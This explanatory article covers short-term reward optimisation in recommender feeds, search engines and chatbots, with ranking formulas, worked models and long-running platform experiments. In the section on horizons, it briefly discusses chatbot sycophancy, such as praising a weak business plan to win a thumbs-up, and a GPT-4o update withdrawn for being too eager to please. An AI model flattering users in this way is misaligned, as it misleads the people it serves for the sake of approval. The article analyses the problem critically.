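# Short-term reward and its long-run effects on users and content creators in deployed AI systems

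## What does it mean to optimise a deployed AI system on short-term reward?

A deployed AI system is one that the public already uses, such as a social media feed, a search engine or a chatbot. Each has to choose among many possible outputs when it ranks posts, lists pages or answers a question. The operator steers these choices with a reward, the number that engineers train or tune the system to raise.

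Most of the signals behind that number arrive quickly. A click takes a second, and a rating of an answer perhaps a minute. Whether the same person still uses the product a year later, and whether it did them any good, becomes clear late or never. Optimising on short-term reward means choosing outputs by the early signals alone. This may work well, since people often click on what they value, but it may also drive away users, or the people who supply the content, in ways that don't show up for months.

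### How a feed ranks posts

The software behind a feed is a recommender system, which picks a few items for each user from a very large stock. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced a post through the 2025 version. When a user opens the main timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. It discards duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model then estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking, replying or reposting.

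An action that a user takes on an item is called an engagement, and the term also covers continuous measures such as minutes watched. To turn the 15 estimates into a ranking, the system multiplies each probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Further multipliers adjust the score. With the code's default settings, a reply from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score.

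Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts even when the model's predictions stay the same. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists some of the weights X used in 2023: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose the model gives a joke a 30% chance of a like, 5% of a repost and 1% of a reply. The joke scores 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.335. A request for advice, with chances of 5%, 1% and 3%, scores 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.44 and appears above the joke. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0. If the other two weights stay at their 2023 values, the joke now scores 0.25 and the request 0.185, so the joke appears first.

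Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are the platform's own judgement of what each reaction is worth. Outsiders can seldom inspect the weights. In the code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all 30 ranking weights default to zero, and the real values load at runtime and can differ between groups of users in an experiment. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, explains that Twitter kept the weights apart from the code because it changed them so often. He considers the overall design standard for major platforms. The design optimises for more than clicks; in the 2023 formula, a predicted "not interested" counted heavily against a post.

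### How a company trains and selects a chatbot

A chatbot writes its responses instead of sorting existing posts, so its operator has to shape how it writes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. Engineers fine-tune a base model, already trained on a large body of text, on examples of ideal responses, and then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less so.

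Training a model on ratings from people, or from a second model that has learned to predict people's preferences, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It uses an approval signal, which is a user's or rater's immediate judgement of an output, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. OpenAI combines approval with other signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour. How much weight each signal gets affects the result, much as the weight given to a reply affects X's feed.

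Before deciding whether to release a newly trained model, OpenAI puts it through automated evaluations, safety checks and hands-on sessions with its own experts. It then runs an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a product. A small number of users receive the new model, and OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If thumbs-up ratings were also part of the training reward, they count in favour of releasing a model that was already trained to get them.

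### Horizon and myopia

The horizon of a system is how far into the future consequences count towards its reward. Reinforcement learning has a standard way of writing this down, the discounted sum of rewards:

G = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and a step may be one post, one answer or one day. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. The weights over all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives a rough length for the horizon, or ten steps at γ = 0.9. An operator who counted in days and cared about the next half-year would need a γ of about 0.994.

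When γ = 0, every term after r₀ vanishes, so G is the reward at the current step. A policy is a rule for choosing outputs, and a myopic policy maximises only the current reward.

Suppose a feed can show clips whose titles promise more than they deliver, or clips with honest titles. The misleading clips earn 1.0 unit of engagement on the first day, but disappointed users then open the app less, and the feed earns only 0.5 on every later day. The honest clips earn 0.8 every day. A myopic policy picks the misleading clips because they earn more on the first day. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, however, the misleading clips are worth 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 and the honest ones 8. The two options tie at γ = 0.4, so even a fairly short horizon is enough to change the choice. These numbers are invented, and it would take experiments to find out whether real users drift away like this.

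The chatbot case looks a little different. Someone describes a weak business plan and asks for an opinion. Praise earns the thumbs-up today, while frank criticism might save the person's money next year, and no later term in the reward records the money. (OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it had become too eager to please.)

Ranking formulas do not usually include a discount factor γ, but a formula works as though γ were zero if every term concerns the user's reaction to the item on the screen. RLHF on single responses has a slightly longer horizon because the rating covers a whole answer, so the reward for its opening words depends on how it ends. The rating still does not cover what the user does next month.

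The horizon a system optimises over is a separate choice from what it measures, and a longer horizon does not fix a bad measure. A system that maximised minutes watched over ten years could still encourage compulsive use, while a myopic policy could serve people quite well if its immediate reward included a good forecast of whether they would return.

### Four places where a company fixes an objective

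The common claim that "platforms maximise engagement" is hard to assess because a company sets objectives in several places at once. The table below uses the four levels of objectives distinguished in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop of platform staff and academics. The interval for company goals comes from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a later workshop with participants from 15 platforms.

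| Level | What it helps to decide | Typical measures | Typical period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Whether a team or the whole company is succeeding | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking content | A quarter or a year |
| Holdout goal | Whether a team's changes have paid off together | Difference from the holdout in daily active users, items shown and quality | 6 to 12 months |
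| Launch test | Whether to release one change | Difference between versions in clicks, items shown and quality | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Ranking formula | Which item to show next | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality | One viewing |

Daily active users, monthly active users and the number of sessions are measures of retention, meaning whether users keep choosing to return. A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users that the company keeps on an old or altered version for months or years to compare with everyone else. For example, Twitter began a holdout in 2016 whose members got a chronological feed.

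TikTok shows how far apart the top and bottom of the table can lie. In 2021 the New York Times obtained an internal document about its algorithm. According to Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, the document named four goals: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, a summary of the leak, gives the company's primary goal as more daily active users. A flowchart traced daily use back to time spent and repeat visits, and traced those in turn largely to likes, comments and the quality of videos. The ranking formula in the document ran roughly as follows:

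P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The press reports did not define the symbols, but P and E presumably stand for predicted probabilities and expected amounts, and V for the value TikTok placed on each. The document, as quoted by Gizmodo Australia, called the equation "highly simplified". Still, all four terms concern one person's reaction to one video. A user's return next month can affect the ranking only if TikTok chose the values V with that in mind.

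Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) names long-term value for people as the primary objective, then describes how the company combines predictions of likes and comments into a single score. In the engineering version of the same explanation, Facebook (2021) adds that it surveys users about whether a post was worth their time and uses the answers to check the values in its formula. A survey answer is a more considered judgement than a click, but it still concerns particular posts and interactions, and users give it long before anyone can know whether they will stay on the platform.

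There is a similar gap between OpenAI's stated aims and its launch tests. OpenAI's August post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), says the company measures success by whether users did what they came to do, not by time spent or clicks. The company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. But the A/B tests it had described in May measured ratings, preferences and usage among a small group. OpenAI said in August that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness. Neither post mentions a holdout, which would be awkward anyway given how often OpenAI releases updates. It made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a six-month trial of any one version would normally have outlasted that version.

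Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and 100,000 or more experiments a year, typically lasting from three days to three months. Everyone at their workshop agreed that the outcomes companies care about most take too long to observe in tests of this length. They describe the standard problem as predicting a change's effect on daily active users over six months from seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits. This applies to feeds and search engines, and they see a similar problem for changes to a chatbot. For subscriptions, if customers renew every 30 days and their renewal dates are evenly spread, fewer than a quarter of them decide whether to renew during a seven-day test. The company therefore has to rely on a surrogate, a short-run measure that it uses to predict the long-run effect.

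Setting the weights in the ranking formula is harder still. Finding the weights that maximise long-term retention would take many large experiments over long periods, and Cunningham and colleagues note that in practice a company can try only a few combinations. The alternative is to look for patterns in past data, but heavy users differ from light ones in ways nobody has recorded. The researchers found no consensus on how best to do it. A company can therefore sincerely want its users to stay for years and still have a ranking formula and a launch process that contain only days' worth of information about them.

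### What might erode

"Erosion" is a loose word for what may follow from optimising on short-term reward. It can refer to the number of users, how much each one uses the system, how well the system serves them, the quality of the content, or the number of people who create it. These outcomes can easily move in opposite directions.

If one million people each spend 30 minutes a day on a feed, they spend 30 million minutes in total. If a tenth of them leave and the rest increase their use to 34 minutes, the total rises to 30.6 million. A team that tracked total time would report success despite a serious loss of daily active users.

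Neither figure measures user welfare, meaning how well a system serves a person's considered interests. People may return to a product out of habit, or because their friends are there, and regret the time they spend on it. Conversely, OpenAI points out that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. To learn about welfare, researchers have to ask people directly or follow what happens in their lives.

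Content quality also needs its own measure. Platforms use quality signals, which are scores for an item that do not depend on who is viewing it, such as clickbait or informativeness scores. The average quality of what a feed shows can drop without any change in what people make, because the ranking favours different items.

The number of creators, meaning the people and organisations that supply what a system shows or draws on, can shrink without viewers noticing if those who remain publish more. An ordinary A/B test is poorly suited to detecting this because it randomises only the viewers. Both groups usually watch material from the same creators, so a creator who quits disappears from both. Cunningham and colleagues make a related point about the long experiments with chronological feeds, which measured effects on viewers but not on creators.

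Evidence about one of these outcomes is therefore not evidence about another. A holdout can show that the number of daily active users stayed level without showing whether those users are better off, and a count of departing creators does not show that the remaining content is worse.

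## How can a system gain engagement now and lose users later?

The number of people using a product depends on how many join and how many leave. Suppose 100 people join each month and a share r of existing users stays each month. The number of users settles at 100 / (1 − r), where departures equal arrivals. A change that raises use but lowers r can look good at first, because the remaining users use the product more and the extra departures take months to add up.

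Consider two ranking policies. Policy A gets 10 units of use per user each month and retains 90% of its users. Policy B gets 9.5 units and retains 92%. Each has 1,000 users in month 0, the month of launch. Policy A is already at its settled level of 100 / 0.10 = 1,000 users, so its total use stays at 10,000 units. Policy B grows towards 100 / 0.08 = 1,250 users:

| Month | Users under B | Total use under B | Total use under A |
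|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,020 | 9,690 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,038 | 9,865 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1,055 | 10,026 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 1,158 | 11,002 | 10,000 |
| Settled | 1,250 | 11,875 | 10,000 |

Policy B is still behind in months 1 and 2, moves ahead in month 3, and has made up all its lost use by month 7. It catches up because two more percentage points of retention lengthen the average user's stay from 10 months to 12.5. In the long run, the two policies would tie if B's use fell to 8 units per user.

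A one-week test would show 5% less use under B than under A. If users leave at a steady rate, 98.1% of B's users would remain after the week, compared with 97.6% of A's, and noise could easily hide a gap that small. A team that relied on this test would probably choose A.

The example assumes that both policies attract the same number of newcomers. If heavier use brings in new people, such as through invitations, B's advantage shrinks, and it disappears if B attracts fewer than about 84 a month. The example also assumes that the policies differ in retention. Long experiments on live platforms have found some reversals of this kind, although the platform staff at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe consider them rare. These reversals could happen in several ways.

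### Trust that fades slowly

People judge a search engine or a feed by many past visits, so they may take a while to react when it gets worse. Suppose a user's expectation moves 5% of the way towards the latest experience at each daily visit. If the share of successful searches drops from 80% to 60%, the user still expects 74% after a week and 61% after about two months.

Engagement may even rise before users leave. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment at Bing in which people who were deliberately given worse results worked harder to refine their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A system that counted queries as engagement would have recorded the extra effort as a gain.

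Workshop participants estimated that half of a ranking change's eventual effect on social media's daily active users appears in about one month. If the effect yet to appear shrinks at a constant proportional rate, a one-week test captures about 15% of the final effect and a two-week test about 28%.

### Clicks that users regret

Someone may click on an item out of curiosity and then be disappointed by it. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls it "tolerance" when someone opens an item, spends time on it and finds that they did not want it. An ordinary ranking model treats the click as a success and recommends more items of the same kind.

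The researchers surveyed users of a Chinese website for software developers. Their second survey received 2,879 valid responses. In it, 59% of respondents said they felt frustrated or felt they had wasted their time after such an episode, and about 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform that kept producing them. People do not always do what they say they will, and the question was worded in a rather leading way.

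The team therefore looked at activity logs from the shopping site Taobao and the video app Kuaishou. Users who had more of these unrewarding interactions in one week were more likely to reduce their activity in the next. But the Taobao result is hard to interpret because the researchers measured both tolerance and activity by counting clicks. Someone who had an unusually busy week would score high on both and would probably click less the following week anyway.

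Better evidence comes from A/B tests that Zou and colleagues ran on a Chinese video platform. The platform's ranking model had counted any click as a success. They changed the rule so that a user also had to watch a larger share of the video than they usually did. The model treated shorter views either as rejections or as weak approval. In four seven-day tests, with 80,000 users in each treated group, next-day retention rose by an average of 0.15% to 0.67%. Time on the platform fell by 1.2% to 1.8% in three of the tests and barely changed in the other. We would expect this pattern if some of the viewing time had been unwanted. But the daily changes in retention ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%, so chance may account for part of the averages, and next-day retention is a very short-run measure.

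### Use borrowed from later days

A notification may bring someone to an app today who would have opened it tomorrow anyway. If it moves 200 visits from tomorrow to today, a one-day test shows 200 extra visits, but a two-day test shows none. If the notification also annoys some people into turning off all future alerts, the total effect is negative.

Spending can shift earlier in the same way. Sigerson and colleagues list "hyper monetization" in games among the cases where reversals are more common, because aggressive selling raises revenue at first but drives players away. They also list pricing tests on travel platforms. Bookings for a given night arrive over a long period, so a short test may capture only the early or only the late bookings. At Airbnb, this problem was enough to give short-run and long-run effects opposite signs.

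The appeal of something new can produce a similar early peak without reducing later use. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Microsoft, distinguishes novelty, where people try a new feature and then lose interest, from primacy, where use grows as they get accustomed to it. A short test overstates the lasting benefit when there is a novelty effect and understates it when there is a primacy effect. Novelty alone usually changes the size of an effect but not its sign. Most of the workshop participants considered novelty effects common, but they disagreed about how often these change a decision. One platform discards the first few days of data.

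### Measurement dominated by the heaviest users

Short A/B tests over-represent people who visit often. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) illustrates this with a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and each of the others has a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day experiment includes all 100 daily visitors and about 50 of the others, so daily visitors make up two-thirds of the sample but only half of all users. Under mild conditions, the bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the experiment, so doubling the length only halves the bias.

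In this small example, a week-long test would include nearly everybody, but it would miss most people who visit about once a month. If such a person has a 1 in 30 chance of visiting on a given day, a seven-day test has only a 21% chance of including them.

Measuring total use gives heavy users even more weight. Suppose the 100 heavy users each spend 60 minutes a day on the site, and light users spend 10 minutes on the days they visit. In a one-day test, a change that raises heavy use by 3% and cuts light use by 20% adds 180 minutes and removes 100. The total rises even though half the population now uses the site a fifth less. A longer test would correct the sample, but the total would still rise. To see the decline, analysts would have to look separately at light users, who may be the closest to leaving.

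### An impulsive and a deliberate self

These mechanisms explain how a test can give misleading results about a change, but not why content that people use more would be worth less to them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers an explanation. It assumes that the platform's operator wants to maximise user welfare but can observe only behaviour, in this case how many items people view in a session.

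Each user in their model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current item, and if it likes the item, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it anticipates what the impulsive self will do there. Four quantities determine the outcome:

- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self.
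- W is what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls moreishness.

At first the user wants to be there. This phase lasts 1 / (1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net value of v − W. Then the deliberate self has had enough and gets nothing more from the content, but the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p / (1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs W. Over a whole session this gives:

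Expected net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Expected items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

If the expected net value is negative, the user stays away. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, only p changes in this table:

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Net value per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

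Engagement can triple while the value to the user falls to zero, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when an operator can vary only moreishness (how strongly content tempts users to keep going), the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. An operator who tracked session length would see it rise steadily until the user suddenly left.

In this model, more engagement is sometimes good for the user. When q rises because the content holds the deliberate self's interest for longer, session length and value increase together. They can also increase together when more gripping content is also better. For example, if v rises steadily from 3 towards 4 as p goes from 0 to 1, value increases until p is about 0.29, then falls, and the user leaves once p exceeds about 0.85.

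The researchers prove that the most engaging content can fail to be the most valuable for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may give less value per item but hold the deliberate self's interest for longer, as a long series of instructional videos does when one short video would have been enough. In the model, switching from content with v = 3 and q = 0.5 to content with v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 lengthens the session from 2 items to 5 and cuts its value from 4 to 2.5, even with no impulsive self. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value.

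An operator cannot tell from session length alone which situation applies, but the number of visitors can help. Suppose that half of the users have an outside option worth W = 1 and the other half have one worth W = 1.5. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.75, with v and q as in the table, lengthens the first half's sessions from 3 items to 5 and drives the other half away. An operator who looked only at the people still visiting would see items per visitor rise by two-thirds and miss that total viewing across the original user base had fallen by a sixth.

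The prediction that users quit assumes that the deliberate self controls the decision to visit and correctly forecasts whether the visit will be worthwhile. Users who underestimated how long they would stay could keep coming back even though the visits left them worse off, and retention figures would not reveal the harm. Users in the model also respond immediately to the content on offer, so the system loses them later only if the operator raises moreishness step by step. Their tastes are fixed, so the model leaves out habit formation and systems that change preferences.

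### Content that a few people love

Users can also lose a lot of value without leaving. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) study a system that shows two items at each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have a moderate value for everyone. Niche items have a very high value for a small share of users and a slightly negative value for the rest, averaging to zero across users. For example, if 1% of users like a niche item, they value it at 99 and everyone else values it at −1. The operator does not know in advance which users like a niche item but can learn from what users choose.

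Engagement here means the user picks one of the two items shown. When a popular item has a value of 1, showing two of them gives an 84% chance of engagement. Replacing one with a niche item raises this to nearly 100% for an enthusiast but lowers it to 76% for anyone else. If one user in a hundred is an enthusiast, gaining about 16 percentage points from that user does not make up for losing about 9 from each of the others. Besbes and colleagues prove that if enthusiasts are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item, however patient the operator is, so the operator never learns which users are enthusiasts.

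The result is different for value. An enthusiast gains so much from a niche item that the average benefit across all users is close to one unit per visit. The average user gets only about 1.9 units from a visit with two popular items.

Besbes and colleagues propose showing everyone one item of each kind at first, and going on with niche items only for users whose choices suggest that they like them. They compare this with showing only popular items, in the limit where enthusiasts become very rare:

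| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in user value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient operator loses little engagement because the trial is short. Most users ignore the niche item at the first visit, and the system then goes back to showing them two popular items. This reduces engagement by roughly a tenth of one engagement per user. A myopic operator counts only that first visit, whereas an operator with a discount factor of 0.99 spreads the loss over about 100 visits. Enthusiasts keep getting what they like. As the discount factor approaches 1, engagement approaches its maximum, and value approaches what an operator could deliver by knowing everyone's taste from the start. Users get about a third less value than that when the operator follows engagement alone. Even at a discount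 factor of 0.999, an operator who cared only about engagement would still show two popular items, because doing so yields 0.011% more engagement.

The result depends on the assumption that enthusiasts are rare and their enjoyment enormous, while each choice counts as one unit of engagement however much the user values it. Showing two items also contributes, because a popular one remains available during the trial. Besbes and colleagues ran simulations with a smoother spread of tastes and an operator who did not know that spread beforehand. Engagement and value again diverged once enthusiasts were rare enough. One of their charts labels user value "long term revenue", but users never leave in the model, so it does not establish that a platform would lose users or revenue because of the lost value.

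### Tests run while the user mix is shifting

In the example of policies A and B, measuring retention accurately would have made the right choice clear. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) shows that even an accurate measurement can fail to do this when users differ. A new algorithm may improve recommendation quality and retention during a test, yet leave the platform with fewer users and lower average quality in the long run.

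New users arrive every period in Ma's model. They differ in a feature that the system can see, which affects how good their recommendations are, and in a hidden inclination to stay, which might reflect personality or free time. Both recommendation quality and this hidden loyalty run from 0 to 1, and the chance that a user leaves in a period is:

(1 − quality) × (1 − loyalty)

Suppose 100 people arrive each period. Half are well served, with recommendations of quality 0.75, and half are poorly served, with recommendations of quality 0.25. Within each group, half have a loyalty of 0.75 and half 0.25. The population settles at about 711. Well-served users make up three-quarters of it because they stay longer.

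A developer now introduces an algorithm that raises quality for the poorly served group from 0.25 to about 0.44 and lowers it for the well-served group from 0.75 to about 0.70. Ma simulates exactly this change, and the formulas in the paper give these results:

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm in a one-period test | New algorithm once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
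| Share of users leaving per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Number of users | 711 | 711 at the start | 686 |

The test looks like a success because the two groups react at different speeds. Poorly served users leave quickly, so better recommendations prevent about 12 departures in the first period. Well-served users rarely leave, so slightly worse recommendations cause only about 9 extra departures in that period. But the most loyal of them now stay for 13.5 periods on average instead of 16, which barely shows in the first period. In the end, the platform gains 59 users from the poorly served group and loses 84 from the other.

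In Ma's simulation, which applies the new algorithm to everyone, the population grows for two periods, then declines, and falls below its old level only in the seventh. If a period were a month, a developer could watch the number of users for half a year and still think the change had worked.

In Ma's model, average recommendation quality and the number of users always rise or fall together once the population has settled, so Ma does not conclude that quality is the wrong goal. The test is biased because it measures the new algorithm on a mix of users that the old algorithm produced.

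The result depends on the assumption that some users would leave much sooner than others. If everyone were alike, a lower departure rate during the test would guarantee a larger population later. The model also requires that people can join and leave freely and that poor recommendations make them more likely to leave, so it does not apply to an internal company tool or to a monopoly that people cannot easily avoid. Both test measures mislead only if the proportional gain in quality for the poorly served group is more than nine times the proportional loss for the well-served group.

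Ma offers no data from a real platform. Most platforms change their algorithms too often for the user population to settle, so Ma suggests looking for cases where a company stopped developing its recommender after layoffs or a merger. Ma leaves open whether a developer could put off the decline indefinitely by continuing to add harmful changes with short-term benefits.

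## What have long experiments on live platforms found?

Some of the longest experiments on social media compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. At a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms reported that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platform and came back less often, and that these gaps lasted for months or years. This is evidence against the idea that ranking by predicted engagement generally drives users away. Platforms have also described a few changes that had opposite early and late effects. Most tests end within weeks, so it is hard to say how common such changes are.

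### Ranked feeds against chronological ones

When Twitter began to personalise its home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the chronological version. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) describe this holdout in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. Another random 4% of accounts got the ranked timeline and served as the comparison group. Twitter added a share of new accounts to each group, and every account stayed in its group permanently. In 2020 the chronological group had nearly two million daily active accounts.

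Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, compared ranked and chronological timelines in November 2021, more than five years into the experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper as finding that people with the chronological timeline had about 38% fewer impressions (posts appearing on their screens) a day, and that the share of these posts that were abusive without breaking Twitter's rules was about 8% higher than on ranked timelines. Because the chronological group saw fewer posts overall, it still saw about a third less of this material in total.

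Impressions measure use, so the 38% gap could combine fewer visits, shorter visits and people who left. Part of the gap may also be because the chronological timeline had fewer posts to show. It includes only posts and reposts from accounts the user follows, so someone who follows few people can reach the end of the new posts, while the ranked timeline adds posts from strangers.

Other features of the experiment probably made the gap smaller. The chronological group still saw posts that ranked users had shared, which Huszár and colleagues expect made the groups more alike. People in the ranked group could also switch temporarily to a chronological view, and Twitter still counted them as ranked.

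*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a shorter experiment, conducted with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election campaign. Consenting users got either the normal feed or a largely chronological one. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the chronological feed reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months.

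An internal Facebook test from 2018 suggests that such losses build up gradually. Time spent on a partly chronological feed was down 3% after 10 days and was still falling when the test ended. If half of the eventual loss appears in the first month, as workshop participants estimated for daily active users, the 3% loss would grow to about 15%.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of predicting engagement. The normal feeds also used quality signals and many other factors, while the chronological versions usually kept some quality filters. In the 2020 experiment, the share of impressions from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram when the feed became chronological, probably because the normal ranking placed such sources lower. People evidently use a ranking system with years of corrections more than a list of recent posts, but they might react differently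 to a feed ranked by predicted engagement alone.

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested a cruder alternative on a TikTok-like platform in India with about 200 million users. The platform showed randomly chosen posts to two million of them and kept the personalised feed for a control group of six million. Users did not have to volunteer, which removes one weakness of the Meta study. Over one month, the random feed reduced time spent by 35% and the number of posts viewed by 14%, from 247 to about 212. Users apparently kept scrolling but spent less time on each post.

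The random feed also reduced the number of toxic posts people saw by 27%. (Kalra counted political posts that attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority.) Users who had seen the most of these posts beforehand cut their total viewing by 23%, and in a later survey they reported spending more time on other platforms. These results show that users miss personalisation when it disappears. They are less useful for the choices companies usually face, because hardly any company would consider launching a random feed. Companies more often need to know whether a personalised feed that does better than another in a short test will still do better a year later.

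### Reversals over months and years

Sigerson et al. and Cunningham et al. have collected several cases in which an early result suggested the wrong direction for the long-run effect. The table omits the size of an effect only where their papers don't report it.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality signals from the ranking for a random group (first results 2019) | After 1 month, about 0.4% more impressions and more activity on most measures | After 2 years, less overall activity |
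| YouTube ranks "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower (reported 2017) | After 3 weeks, 0.5% less watch time | After 3 months, more watch time than in the holdout |
| YouTube stops maximising clicks alone and adds watch time (2012) | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications (reported 2022) | Less time spent | After 1 year, more time spent |
| Bing deliberately gives worse search results (reported 2013) | More effort spent on refining queries | Fewer return visits |

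Facebook's experiment on quality signals lasted longest. Its staff called it the "minimal integrity holdout", and they saw the biggest impact when they switched off the signals for clickbait and for "adsfarm" pages, which exist mainly to carry advertising. A gain of 0.4% in impressions is small, but on a platform of Facebook's size a team could easily have treated it as a reason to drop both signals. The table's two-year result suggests that dropping them would have been a mistake, but nobody can work out how large a mistake without a figure for the later loss.

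YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos showed the opposite pattern, with watch time falling first. It was still down after three weeks, so a team running a two-week test to raise watch time would have rejected the change. Both YouTube and Facebook found that early results were misleading for content that attracts attention and then disappoints. This fits the idea that users take time to lose or regain trust in what a feed offers.

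The notification result fits the idea of borrowed use. People who received fewer alerts spent less time on Facebook at first, perhaps because they skipped or delayed some visits. After a year, they spent more time there than the control group. One possible reason is that people pay more attention to notifications that are usually worth opening.

Only three of the five cases are strict sign reversals, where a single measure changes direction. These are Facebook's two experiments and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos. Bing's early figures were for queries and its later ones were for visits. When YouTube changed its goal in 2012, clicks fell and retention rose, but retention may have been rising from the first day. A company that watched only clicks would have drawn the wrong conclusion, but it might have avoided this by choosing a better measure, without running a longer test.

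Hiding toxic content can reduce how much people use a platform. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen people for six weeks. These people spent less time on the platforms, saw fewer advertisements and moved some of their time to other social media.

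The experiment may have been too short to detect a reversal, since Facebook's group without quality signals was still ahead after one month. But toxic content may also affect retention differently from clickbait, because a misleading headline disappoints most people who click on it, whereas someone who opens an angry political post may get exactly what they wanted. Kalra's result supports this explanation, since the people who had seen the most toxic posts reduced their viewing most when the feed stopped showing them such posts. Platforms may still have good reasons to remove toxic posts even if doing so never increases retention.

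### Users who learn to ignore ads

Changes in users are easier to see in advertising. If a search engine shows more ads, people may click on a smaller share of them for two reasons. The additional ads may be less relevant, which lowers the click rate immediately. People may also learn from experience that ads are not worth looking at, which takes longer and carries over to other ads.

In an invented example, a results page has two ads, each with a 5% chance of a click, for an average of 0.10 clicks per page. Adding a third ad with a 2% chance raises the average to 0.12, a gain of 20%. If users then become a fifth less likely to click on any ad, the average falls to 0.096, below the original 0.10. A drop of only one-sixth would be enough to cancel the 20% gain. If every click earns the same amount, a third ad followed by the larger drop raises revenue in a short test but lowers it in the long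 run.

In 2015, Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang published a study that separated the immediate effect of ads from what people learn by seeing them. They showed two groups different ads for a period, then showed both groups the same ads. If one group still clicked less, the difference had to come from what people had learned earlier.

This method measures learning only after the treatment ends. To track learning during the experiment, the researchers kept one group on the changed ads throughout and each day showed the same ads to a new random set of users for that day only. Only the first group had been seeing these ads for weeks, so any gap in clicks between the two was again a sign of learning.

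Sigerson and colleagues report that the effects in Google's experiments rose steeply at first and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve. On mobile phones, the learned effects were still growing after many weeks. The music service Pandora, which varied the number of audio ads for almost two years, also found that the effects grew over time and could be more than twice as large after one year as after two months.

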